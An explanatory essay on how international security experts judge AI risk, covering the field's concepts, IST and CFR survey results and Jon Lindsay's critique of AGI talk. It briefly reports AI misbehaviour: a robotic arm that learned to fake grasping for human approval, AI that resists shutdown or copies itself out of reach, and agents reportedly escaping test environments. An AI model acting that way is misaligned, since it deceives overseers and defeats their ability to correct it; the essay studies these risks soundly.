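# Skepticism about AI risk among international security experts

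## Who the security communities are and which AI risks they judge

International security is the study and practice of keeping states at peace with one another, and of fighting when peace fails. The field has no settled limits, but *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses the term broadly to cover whatever maintains peace and stability among states. People in this field have long dealt with dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons, missiles, cyber operations and drones. In recent years they have also had to judge two warnings about advanced artificial intelligence, that it could give one country lasting power over all the others and that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them doubt one warning or both, but often the same people worry a good deal about AI that picks the wrong target or feeds a false alarm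 into a nuclear crisis. The label "AI skeptic" is therefore not very informative in this field unless it specifies which danger the person doubts.

Some members of the community are political scientists and historians at universities who study why wars start, how threats work and when arms control lasts. Think tanks employ people with much the same training to write for governments. The best known include the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, which began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War. At RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, strategists, economists and political scientists now work with technologists on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work.

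Another community consists of practitioners, who hold or have held government posts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of those officials had served in the Defense Department, about a third in the State Department and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries.

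Training in international security starts with states. No higher authority can enforce promises between them, so each government must protect its own survival and guess what the others intend. The evidence comes mostly from historical cases, such as the July crisis of 1914 or the Cuban missile crisis. A large share of these cases concern organizations that failed, such as staffs that ignored a warning, crews that trusted a faulty display, or armies that bought a weapon and never learned to use it. People with this background tend to ask who will adopt a new technology and how the opponent will respond. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a guest with a wired jaw at a feast.

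The field's central idea is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that an attack is not worthwhile. The strategist Karl Mueller distinguishes two kinds in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with a University of Pennsylvania center. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example by hardening and hiding AI facilities, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Nuclear deterrence depends on punishment, so it requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that nobody can find.

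Deterrence can go wrong even when nobody wants a war. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten its neighbors, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a cyber version, in which governments feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis comes. An agency may do this only to see attacks coming, but to the target, the intrusion looks the same as preparation for an attack.

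Some scholars also study how officials and experts come to treat something as a threat. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver coined the term securitization for presenting an issue as a grave threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. A minister who calls migration an invasion and sends troops to the border is securitizing migration. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who works on military technology, applies the term to discussions of AGI.

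### What AI safety researchers study

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions, and how to prevent it. Many come from computer science, and much of their evidence comes from experiments on AI models. They begin their analysis with the AI system, while security scholars begin with the state. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest they have to a common reference work. It is the second edition of a report that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England.

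Security experts do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Each contributor to the RAND collection defined it separately. Kreps and colleagues report that most had in mind a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range and with some autonomy. One system that could do the jobs of an accountant, a programmer and an intelligence analyst would qualify. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), uses to mean a system far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. Such a system might do decades of physics research in a month. Writers sometimes treat the two as the same thing, as Zweibelson (2026) does in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press. Readers may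 then reject AGI when their real objection is to superintelligence.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives the example of a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using approval from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. Misalignment differs from unreliability in a way that matters to a military buyer. More capability usually helps an unreliable system, but CNAS argues that a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things may only get better at finding them.

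Loss of control means that an AI operates outside human direction and people have no reliable way to regain control. A model that copied itself onto computers its developers could not reach would be a clear case. Official definitions differ in how strict they are. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a model ignored a shutdown command and an engineer then cut the power, the incident might count under the European wording but would not under Bengio's.

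An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as an inescapable worldwide tyranny. A war that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that security scholars should treat existential risks as part of their own subject, under the name of existential security.

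### Five claims that go by the name of AI risk

"AI risk" runs together at least five claims, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

The simplest risk is misuse by adversaries, in which terrorists, criminals or hostile governments use AI to do harm that they otherwise could not do, or could not do as cheaply. Mitre's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described AI as a "malicious mentor" that talks a nonexpert through making a dangerous weapon. It also cautions, as security experts often do, that someone who knows how to build a weapon of mass destruction is still some way from building one.

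Military AI can fail without an enemy causing the failure, as older automated systems have. According to CNAS, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi Scud through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three. Engineers could trace the rules in that software line by line, but modern AI learns its behavior from data, and nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will behave in a new situation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the risk. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort.

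A third claim is that AI could destabilize relations between nuclear powers. By sifting sensor data, it might help one side track the other's submarines and mobile missiles. The other side, no longer sure that it could retaliate, would feel pressure in a crisis to escalate before it was too late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such a risk structural because it arises without misuse or malfunction. They compare it to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one reading of the war's origins, forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the US Navy's new missile submarines, some of them not yet on their first deployment, would face detection methods that nobody had expected within the boats' working lives. Mueller argues in the RAND collection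 that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if the fear is unfounded.

The idea of a decisive lead goes much further. It means that one state gets so far ahead through AI that it can impose its will on all its rivals. Mitre gives the example of a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. The argument usually relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster, until a lead of months becomes one that nobody can close. Mitre also allows for other ways AI could shift power, and observes in the same testimony that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it first.

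The last risk is loss of control ending in extinction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the usual argument in steps. Some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of these develop misaligned goals, and some of the misaligned ones seek power to reach their goals. Their success leaves humanity disempowered, which amounts to an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on every step, so a skeptic needs to refute only one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that AI specialists themselves disagreed. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it severe enough to deserve attention anyway.

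The two communities' lists of dangers omit different risks. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They have chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but none on nuclear stability or dominance by one state. Mitre's five problems include instability, wonder weapons and an AI that resists being turned off, but not the ordinary breakdown of a military system already in service. Someone who learned the subject from one list could easily think that people who learned it from the other had overlooked the important dangers.

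Imagine a retired air force colonel who spent ten years on nuclear war plans and now teaches at a staff college. She expects AI to help terrorists with pathogens and malware. She remembers the Patriot missile failures, and her greatest fear is that an early-warning system will report a nonexistent attack to a tired officer who believes it. She also thinks that better submarine detection could make the next crisis between nuclear powers much harder to stop. But when someone tells her that AI will let one country disarm another, she asks how anybody would test such a strike beforehand, and what the victim would be doing during the years of preparation. She also asks how AI would exterminate humanity, and why nobody would stop it in time. She may be wrong on both counts. A pollster would count her as alarmed if the question was whether AI endangers national security, but as a skeptic if it was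 about extinction.

The colonel is invented, but the political scientist James Fearon holds a view close to part of hers. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI will not make any state invulnerable to nuclear retaliation. He reasons that a disarming strike would be enormously complex, that no one could rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys and disconnected systems. He does worry that AGI might put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of small groups and individuals.

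It makes sense to divide the claims where the colonel does. Misuse, accidents and nuclear instability can all arise from AI that already exists or from modest improvements on it, while a decisive lead and human extinction both depend on systems much more powerful than those now in use. Rapid progress in AI would therefore mainly challenge her skepticism about a decisive lead and extinction. Repeated failures of AI systems in the field would mostly confirm the concerns she already has.

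### How AI entered the security debate

In the 2010s security experts treated AI mainly as a question about weapons and the balance of power. In 2014 diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva began discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Bob Work, the US deputy defense secretary in those years, thought his country would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed", as quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They report that by early 2019 governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans and analysts were asking how AI would affect second-strike forces. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had jointly warned about superintelligence in 2014, but strategists mostly ignored such warnings. Zweibelson recalls that until quite recently strategists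 could laugh as the AI futurists left the room.

That became harder in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit included both misuse and loss of control. AGI became a national security question in its own right after June 2024, when the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Mitre's Senate testimony came on March 25, 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a meeting in Ottawa the next day, where about 30 people, including Canadian security and intelligence officials,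 worked through futures that ranged from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence. Political attention was moving the other way. Brookings notes, with approval, that policymakers at the Paris AI summit that February had turned away from existential risk. A year later Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were still torn between hearing that AI "will end the human race" and hearing that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

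## What surveys show security professionals believe

Few surveys have asked security professionals about advanced AI. The best evidence so far is a survey of 111 American specialists by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank. They knew of no earlier public data on this group. Most respondents expect AGI by 2032, contrary to the common picture of a field that dismisses AGI as hype. The median respondent puts the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at about one in three. But most also put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent, so they mainly doubt that losing control of AI would lead to extinction.

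How far this carries over to the wider community depends on who the 111 are, and they are an unusual group.

### How IST found its 111 people

IST started the project in October 2025 under the name AI Risk Barometer. The name alludes to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. IST similarly wanted to compare the risk that national security professionals see in AI with the risk they would accept. The team wrote the questions between January and March 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction. It sent 350 invitations and collected answers from April 30 to July 15. The survey had more than 70 questions, and respondents could claim $150 for taking part. Sixteen of them answered in an interview.

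The researchers invited people through their professional networks and followed up suggestions from participants, methods known as convenience and snowball sampling. This approach was unlikely to reach security professionals with no special interest in AI, such as an infantry colonel or a Korea desk officer, and the sample tilts heavily toward people who already work on AI. About 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. More than half named technology or technology policy as their field, compared with 35 percent for defense, command and weapons.

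Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that their sample probably overrepresents people who regard AI as an important policy issue. Sample size cannot prevent this bias, because inviting more people through the same networks would have brought in more people of the same kind. Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, are less careful in the foreword, where they write that they chose a sample size "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased".

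The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause. In October 2025 the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and a funder's strong views don't make the survey answers false. But they are a good reason to read the tables before the press release, because the two differ.

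### What they fear most

The researchers asked each respondent to rank the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, appeared on 72 percent of the lists, followed by automated disinformation at 51 percent. Security holes in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39 percent. Ceding agency is the closest of the leading answers to loss of control, but it describes a slow handover of decisions, not a machine revolt. One respondent worried about not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied".

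The top concern about military AI was that machines would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can follow, which 62 percent of respondents put among their three greatest worries. Ninety-six percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Support for other limits was weaker, and only 56 percent would forbid AI to kill without human authorization. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to lower that risk.

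Respondents could also answer extra questions in their own specialties. Those who answered the nuclear weapons questions leaned against putting AI into command systems, and most who answered the biological weapons questions thought AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Forty-two people answered the cybersecurity questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, although only 16 percent of the whole sample, or about 18 people, named cybersecurity as a field of expertise. Some 92 percent of those who answered said AI agents can already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent said agents match human experts at particular tasks. Large majorities expected big gains for defenders, but 57 percent thought the balance would shift toward attackers in the near term. Their reasons were that attacks will become more frequent, come faster than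 defenders can respond, and require less skill to launch.

The cyber panel expected AI to do harm through weaknesses that security professionals have complained about for decades, not through a new kind of attack that no one could stop. One respondent doubted that AI would "break security" and expected it to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Others pointed to water systems, rural power companies and town governments, which have the fewest people to fix those gaps. A person can hold this view and still think that AI is extremely capable.

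### AGI soon, extinction unlikely

The researchers asked each person to name the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The median 50 percent year was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents named 2035 or earlier. The questionnaire described AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, so a loose definition does not explain these early dates. The median year for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038. Twenty respondents, 18 percent of the sample, answered that this step would never happen, which is the survey's clearest count of outright skeptics about superintelligence.

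The dates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, as if someone saw a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2030. The researchers kept the middle year and discarded the other two. Security professionals routinely estimate likelihoods, but many are evidently not used to doing it in this form.

Respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 percent of them gave at least 10 percent. Answers varied widely, and few were close to the median. About a quarter of respondents put the probability at 15 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 75 percent or higher.

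*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, stated that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". This mistakes the median probability that respondents gave for the share of respondents who expected loss of control. Half of them put the chance at 33 percent or less, which means they did not expect it to happen. Given the spread of the answers, the share who thought loss of control more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a stronger version from the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the median respondent thought it probably would not.

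The answers also depend on how respondents understood the question. In its press release, IST describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but in the full report it mentions only AI that operates outside human control. An agent that ignored its instructions for a weekend until an engineer shut it down would fit only the second description. A respondent with that agent in mind could answer 75 percent without being especially worried about the future of humanity.

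The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents put the probability below 10 percent, typically between 1 and 5 percent, while 26 percent put it at 10 percent or more. A majority put the probability of extinction within the next fifty years below 1 percent.

The typical respondent thinks that humans may well lose control of AI, but that this probably will not kill ten million people and almost certainly will not kill everyone. These beliefs are consistent if most losses of control are small or if people recover from them. The survey format probably also explains some of the gap between the estimates. Respondents typed in their own number for loss of control but picked from preset ranges for catastrophe and extinction. People who type in a number tend to choose a round one like 20 or 50, while a list with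 several low ranges makes low answers look normal. Still, a drop from 33 percent to below 1 percent seems too large for format alone to explain.

### The claim that 61 percent see too much risk

The result IST has publicized most is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The calculation behind this figure is not straightforward.

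Besides estimating the risk of a catastrophe involving ten million deaths, respondents said how much of that risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent felt too uncertain to name one. The researchers then compared each person's estimate with that person's limit.

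Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. The 34 who put it in the same range or higher make up 61 percent of the 56 but only 31 percent of the full sample. If the other 55 had also given concrete answers, the full-sample figure could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. The 56 are not a random sample of a larger group, and even if they were, the margin of error on the 61 percent would be about 13 points either way.

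The 61 percent figure counts respondents who judged the risk to be at or above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in several places that most respondents judged it to be above their limit, but only 45 percent of the 56 respondents did. The remaining nine people in the 61 percent chose the same range for their estimate and their limit, which makes their answers hard to interpret. For example, someone who estimated the risk at below 1 percent and would accept a risk of below 1 percent is included in the 61 percent, but might be a skeptic with strict standards.

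The figure also does not measure fear of rogue AI. A plague that terrorists engineered with a chatbot's help would presumably count as an AI-caused catastrophe, and these respondents feared misuse most. Mauro reports that, at the launch, Tkeshelashvili nevertheless tied the result to humans losing control over AI.

With all of that taken out, 25 security specialists still think the chance of AI killing ten million people is higher than their country should tolerate, and 22 think it is lower. This is a real division, but it doesn't establish what the profession as a whole believes.

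### The dissenters, and whether to race

Some respondents thought questions about AGI were the wrong ones to ask. One denied that AGI and superintelligence are "useful constructs to inform policy". Another thought the government could improve its capabilities with AI whether or not AGI is likely. Several suspected a commercial motive, and one predicted that companies would keep using shifting definitions "to create hype for investment". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this group a vocal minority but do not say how large it was. The comments could hardly have given a reliable count, since they were optional and people who feel strongly are more likely to write them.

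Some of these critics were still concerned about AI. One complained that the community was "vastly overestimating the gains" from current systems and vastly underestimating the risks. Others wrote that the models fail badly in national security work today, or that language models are too unreliable to depend on.

The more common complaint was that colleagues do not take AI seriously enough. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Many described an establishment that thinks it has years to prepare and learns about new capabilities months late. If they are right, the people IST did not survey care less about AGI than its respondents do.

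Respondents split almost evenly on how policy should weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 38 percent choosing balance, 32 percent leaning toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Only 2 percent gave speed strong priority. One respondent commented that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so held back innovation, while others wanted to spend more on arms control even if the country lost some raw capability. Support for restraint was stronger on weapons, with 61 percent saying the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled systems and 10 percent opposed. Only 10 percent would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

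### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organization, began a larger survey on the same day as IST. It invited its own members and those of partner institutes abroad. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal 2026) reports on 362 responses collected between April 30 and June 16, of which 237 covered every section. Among the roughly 230 people who described themselves, 28 percent (about 65 people) gave international relations or security studies as their main field, and 17 percent gave AI or computer science. Brandt and Segal do not report the first group's answers separately.

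The main question asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, the most advanced systems at the time, by 2035. Respondents moved a slider between two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Forty-six percent leaned toward concentration and 54 percent toward diffusion. Only 10 percent placed the slider near the middle, between 40 and 60 on the hundred-point scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects ever larger models, which only a few actors can afford, to remain the best, while the other expects cheaper methods or better chips to let more actors compete.

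Someone who expects dozens of independent builders of frontier AI can hardly also expect one state to dominate the rest through AI, so the 54 percent who expect that many are mostly doubters of AI supremacy. The 46 percent who expect fewer do not all believe in it, because two or three capable actors might well include both the United States and China, and the two could hold each other in check, as nuclear powers have.

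Responses differed widely by age. Only 32 percent of respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those between 35 and 49. The older group was also the largest, and excluding it reverses the majority, with about 57 percent of respondents between 35 and 64 expecting concentration. Older experts may remember more technologies that started out in a few hands and spread, or younger ones may follow AI more closely. The published figures can't show whether either explanation is right, but the age gap is a good reason not to treat the 54 percent as the considered opinion of the foreign policy world.

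Respondents disagreed much less about governance. More than 80 percent expected international rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. Respondents also expected AI in military systems to make war between great powers more likely.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, though, contains no question about AGI, human extinction or the probability of losing control of AI, which are the subjects of the doubts that matter most for this debate. The closest question asked respondents to rank four sources of escalation, including autonomous weapons that act without adequate human control.

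### Are they more skeptical than AI researchers?

It is hard to tell whether security professionals doubt these dangers more than the people who build and study AI do. Security professionals appear to expect advanced AI sooner and to worry less about extinction, but neither comparison is very reliable.

The usual benchmark is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. IST's median for AGI is fifteen years earlier, but its survey took place in mid-2026, and the benchmark survey in the fall of 2023. AI researchers' forecasts had moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, so the passage of time could explain the whole difference. Wording could also explain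 it, because the 2023 survey's date was 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent on one version of the extinction question, which the paper reused. Most of IST's respondents gave less than 1 percent. But the researchers' question set no deadline and covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It therefore included a future in which people survive but machines permanently run everything, which IST's extinction question did not. Security professionals may be less worried than AI researchers about the end of humanity, but the questions are too different for the size of the gap to mean much.

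*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of AI specialists, reports far more alarming estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10 percent if nobody took extra precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, it was 21.5 percent.

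But Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe than IST, which required ten million deaths. Their definition included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a wave of cybercrime could qualify without killing anyone.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths caused by AI | 2050 | 26 percent gave a probability of 10 percent or more |
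| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human extinction caused by AI | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1 percent |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median of 5 percent |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Average above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks |

The two communities also overlap. Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the IST survey, is one of the Delphi study's many coauthors. The two panels also had similar top concerns, most commonly weapons and cyberattacks among the Delphi experts and misuse among IST's respondents.

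Some AI experts are skeptical too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Many security professionals probably also think the danger is exaggerated but still want somebody to work on it.

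### Who is missing from the samples

The choice of respondents can change a survey's results substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reused the question about extinction with people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI. Their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, around ten times the figure for AI researchers. Self-selection seems the most likely explanation, though the paper mentions other possible causes, including small changes in wording and the two years between the surveys.

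IST's sample is surely less extreme than an audience that came to hear about AI catastrophe, but a similar selection effect applies. People who spend their days on AI risk are more likely to know IST, accept its invitation and finish a long questionnaire. The early date for AGI and the high odds of losing control are therefore less credible, since such people would be expected to give those answers. The low odds of extinction are more believable because they run against the sample's bias. If security specialists who work on AI mostly put the odds of extinction below 1 percent, their less interested colleagues are unlikely to be more worried.

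A survey of professionals with a broader focus points mildly in the same direction. For *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), the Atlantic Council surveyed 357 strategists and professional forecasters on subjects from war to climate change. *Welcome to 2035* reports that 58 percent expected AI to have a positive effect, on balance, on global affairs over the next ten years, up 7 points from a year earlier. However, they answered in late 2024, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm while fearing a small chance of disaster.

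The IST results may also be out of date. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, days before AI companies and the British government began disclosing incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. According to IST, Tkeshelashvili is sure that these incidents would have influenced the answers.

All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, as were most of CFR's, 84 percent of whom said they were based in North America. The United States has the leading AI companies, and its government treats AI as a contest with China. A planner in Beijing, or an official in a country that will buy its AI from abroad, could reasonably rank the dangers differently, but neither survey can show what such people think.

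The surveys also don't cover academic scholars of war and diplomacy as a group. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy project (TRIP), based at William & Mary in Virginia, has polled international relations scholars for many years and would be the natural place to ask them. It is unclear whether TRIP has ever asked its respondents about AGI or extinction. For now, the best guide to what these scholars believe is their published work, which overrepresents those interested enough in AI to write about it.

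## The case that AGI is a confused and oversold idea

Few scholars of war reject AGI as completely as Jon Lindsay. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He calls this an unpopular opinion, and it is unpopular among the specialists in the IST survey, whose median date for AGI was 2032. He rejects the idea of one system that beats people at everything, but he expects machines to keep beating people at particular tasks, as they do at chess, and he thinks military automation has a long and complicated future.

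The essay is a humorous polemic. "Scatology" refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as the speech of people who don't care whether what they say is true, and Lindsay applies the word both to chatbots and to the people who sell them. He argues that AGI has no stable definition, that accounts of it contradict themselves, that the people who spread these accounts profit from them, and that machines cannot supply the judgment that war requires. Only the last argument concerns what machines can do. The other three are about how people talk about AGI, and they could all be right even if AGI arrived next year.

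### A term with no fixed meaning

Lindsay finds that AGI has been defined variously as human-level intelligence, better-than-human thinking in every area, skill at economically useful work, and a new form of superintelligent life. These definitions differ so much that a defense minister who hears "AGI by 2030" from one adviser and "no AGI by 2030" from another cannot tell whether the two disagree. One may mean software that does most office work, and the other a superintelligent life form.

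But the vagueness of the term "AGI" is not evidence about what machines will be able to do. Some forecasters have also stopped relying on the term. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives dates for two narrower milestones. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. The other is AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks. These forecasts can turn out false, although people might still argue about borderline cases.

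Lindsay's own estimate depends on a demanding definition, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities "in all areas". A machine that outperformed every physicist, lawyer and general but wrote worse poems than the best poets would not qualify. Low odds are easy to defend under that definition but of little use to a war planner, because a system could upset the military balance well before it met the standard. Still, the disagreement is also about what AI will be able to do and when. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which comes close to what Lindsay has in mind.

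### Whether the stories contradict themselves

Lindsay's main example here is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. The book says that AI will be a key determinant of world order, but also that it is a destabilizing force. It says that leaders will be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, but also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay invokes the principle of explosion, the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone accepts both that AI will bring order and that it will not. The first claim implies that either AI will bring order or Belgium will conquer France, because an "or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. The second claim rules out the first half, so it follows that Belgium will conquer France.

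The logic is sound, but Kissinger's pairs are not strict contradictions. Nuclear weapons have shaped the order among states since 1945 and could also destroy it. A guided bomb can precisely hit a building that its crew chose because of a bad report. Lindsay also contrasts the boundless abundance that OpenAI's Sam Altman predicts with the extinction that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts. At least one prediction must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't make either incoherent.

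A better version of the complaint would be that a story compatible with every outcome cannot guide anyone. Some talk about AGI fits that description, but the scenario Lindsay mocks most, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and the story then splits into a good and a bad ending, fits it less well. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tried to make that scenario concrete enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, but the predictions were specific enough to be found too fast, so the scenario was not compatible with every outcome.

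Lindsay is also a little unfair about the date. He describes prophets who tell the world that a godlike machine will arise in 2027. Two days before his essay appeared, Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to theirs explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Who profits from the hopes and fears

Lindsay's argument from motive is more persuasive, and many security experts share it. He argues that both utopian and apocalyptic claims about AGI help sell AI. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in US data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029, money that is easier to raise if investors think AGI will solve every other scientific problem. AI companies that ask for safety rules may be asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Defense contractors and the offices that buy from them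 benefit from the prospect that China or Russia will win the race for superintelligence. Lindsay sees a precedent in cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic cyberwar has drawn attention away from espionage, which is duller and far more common.

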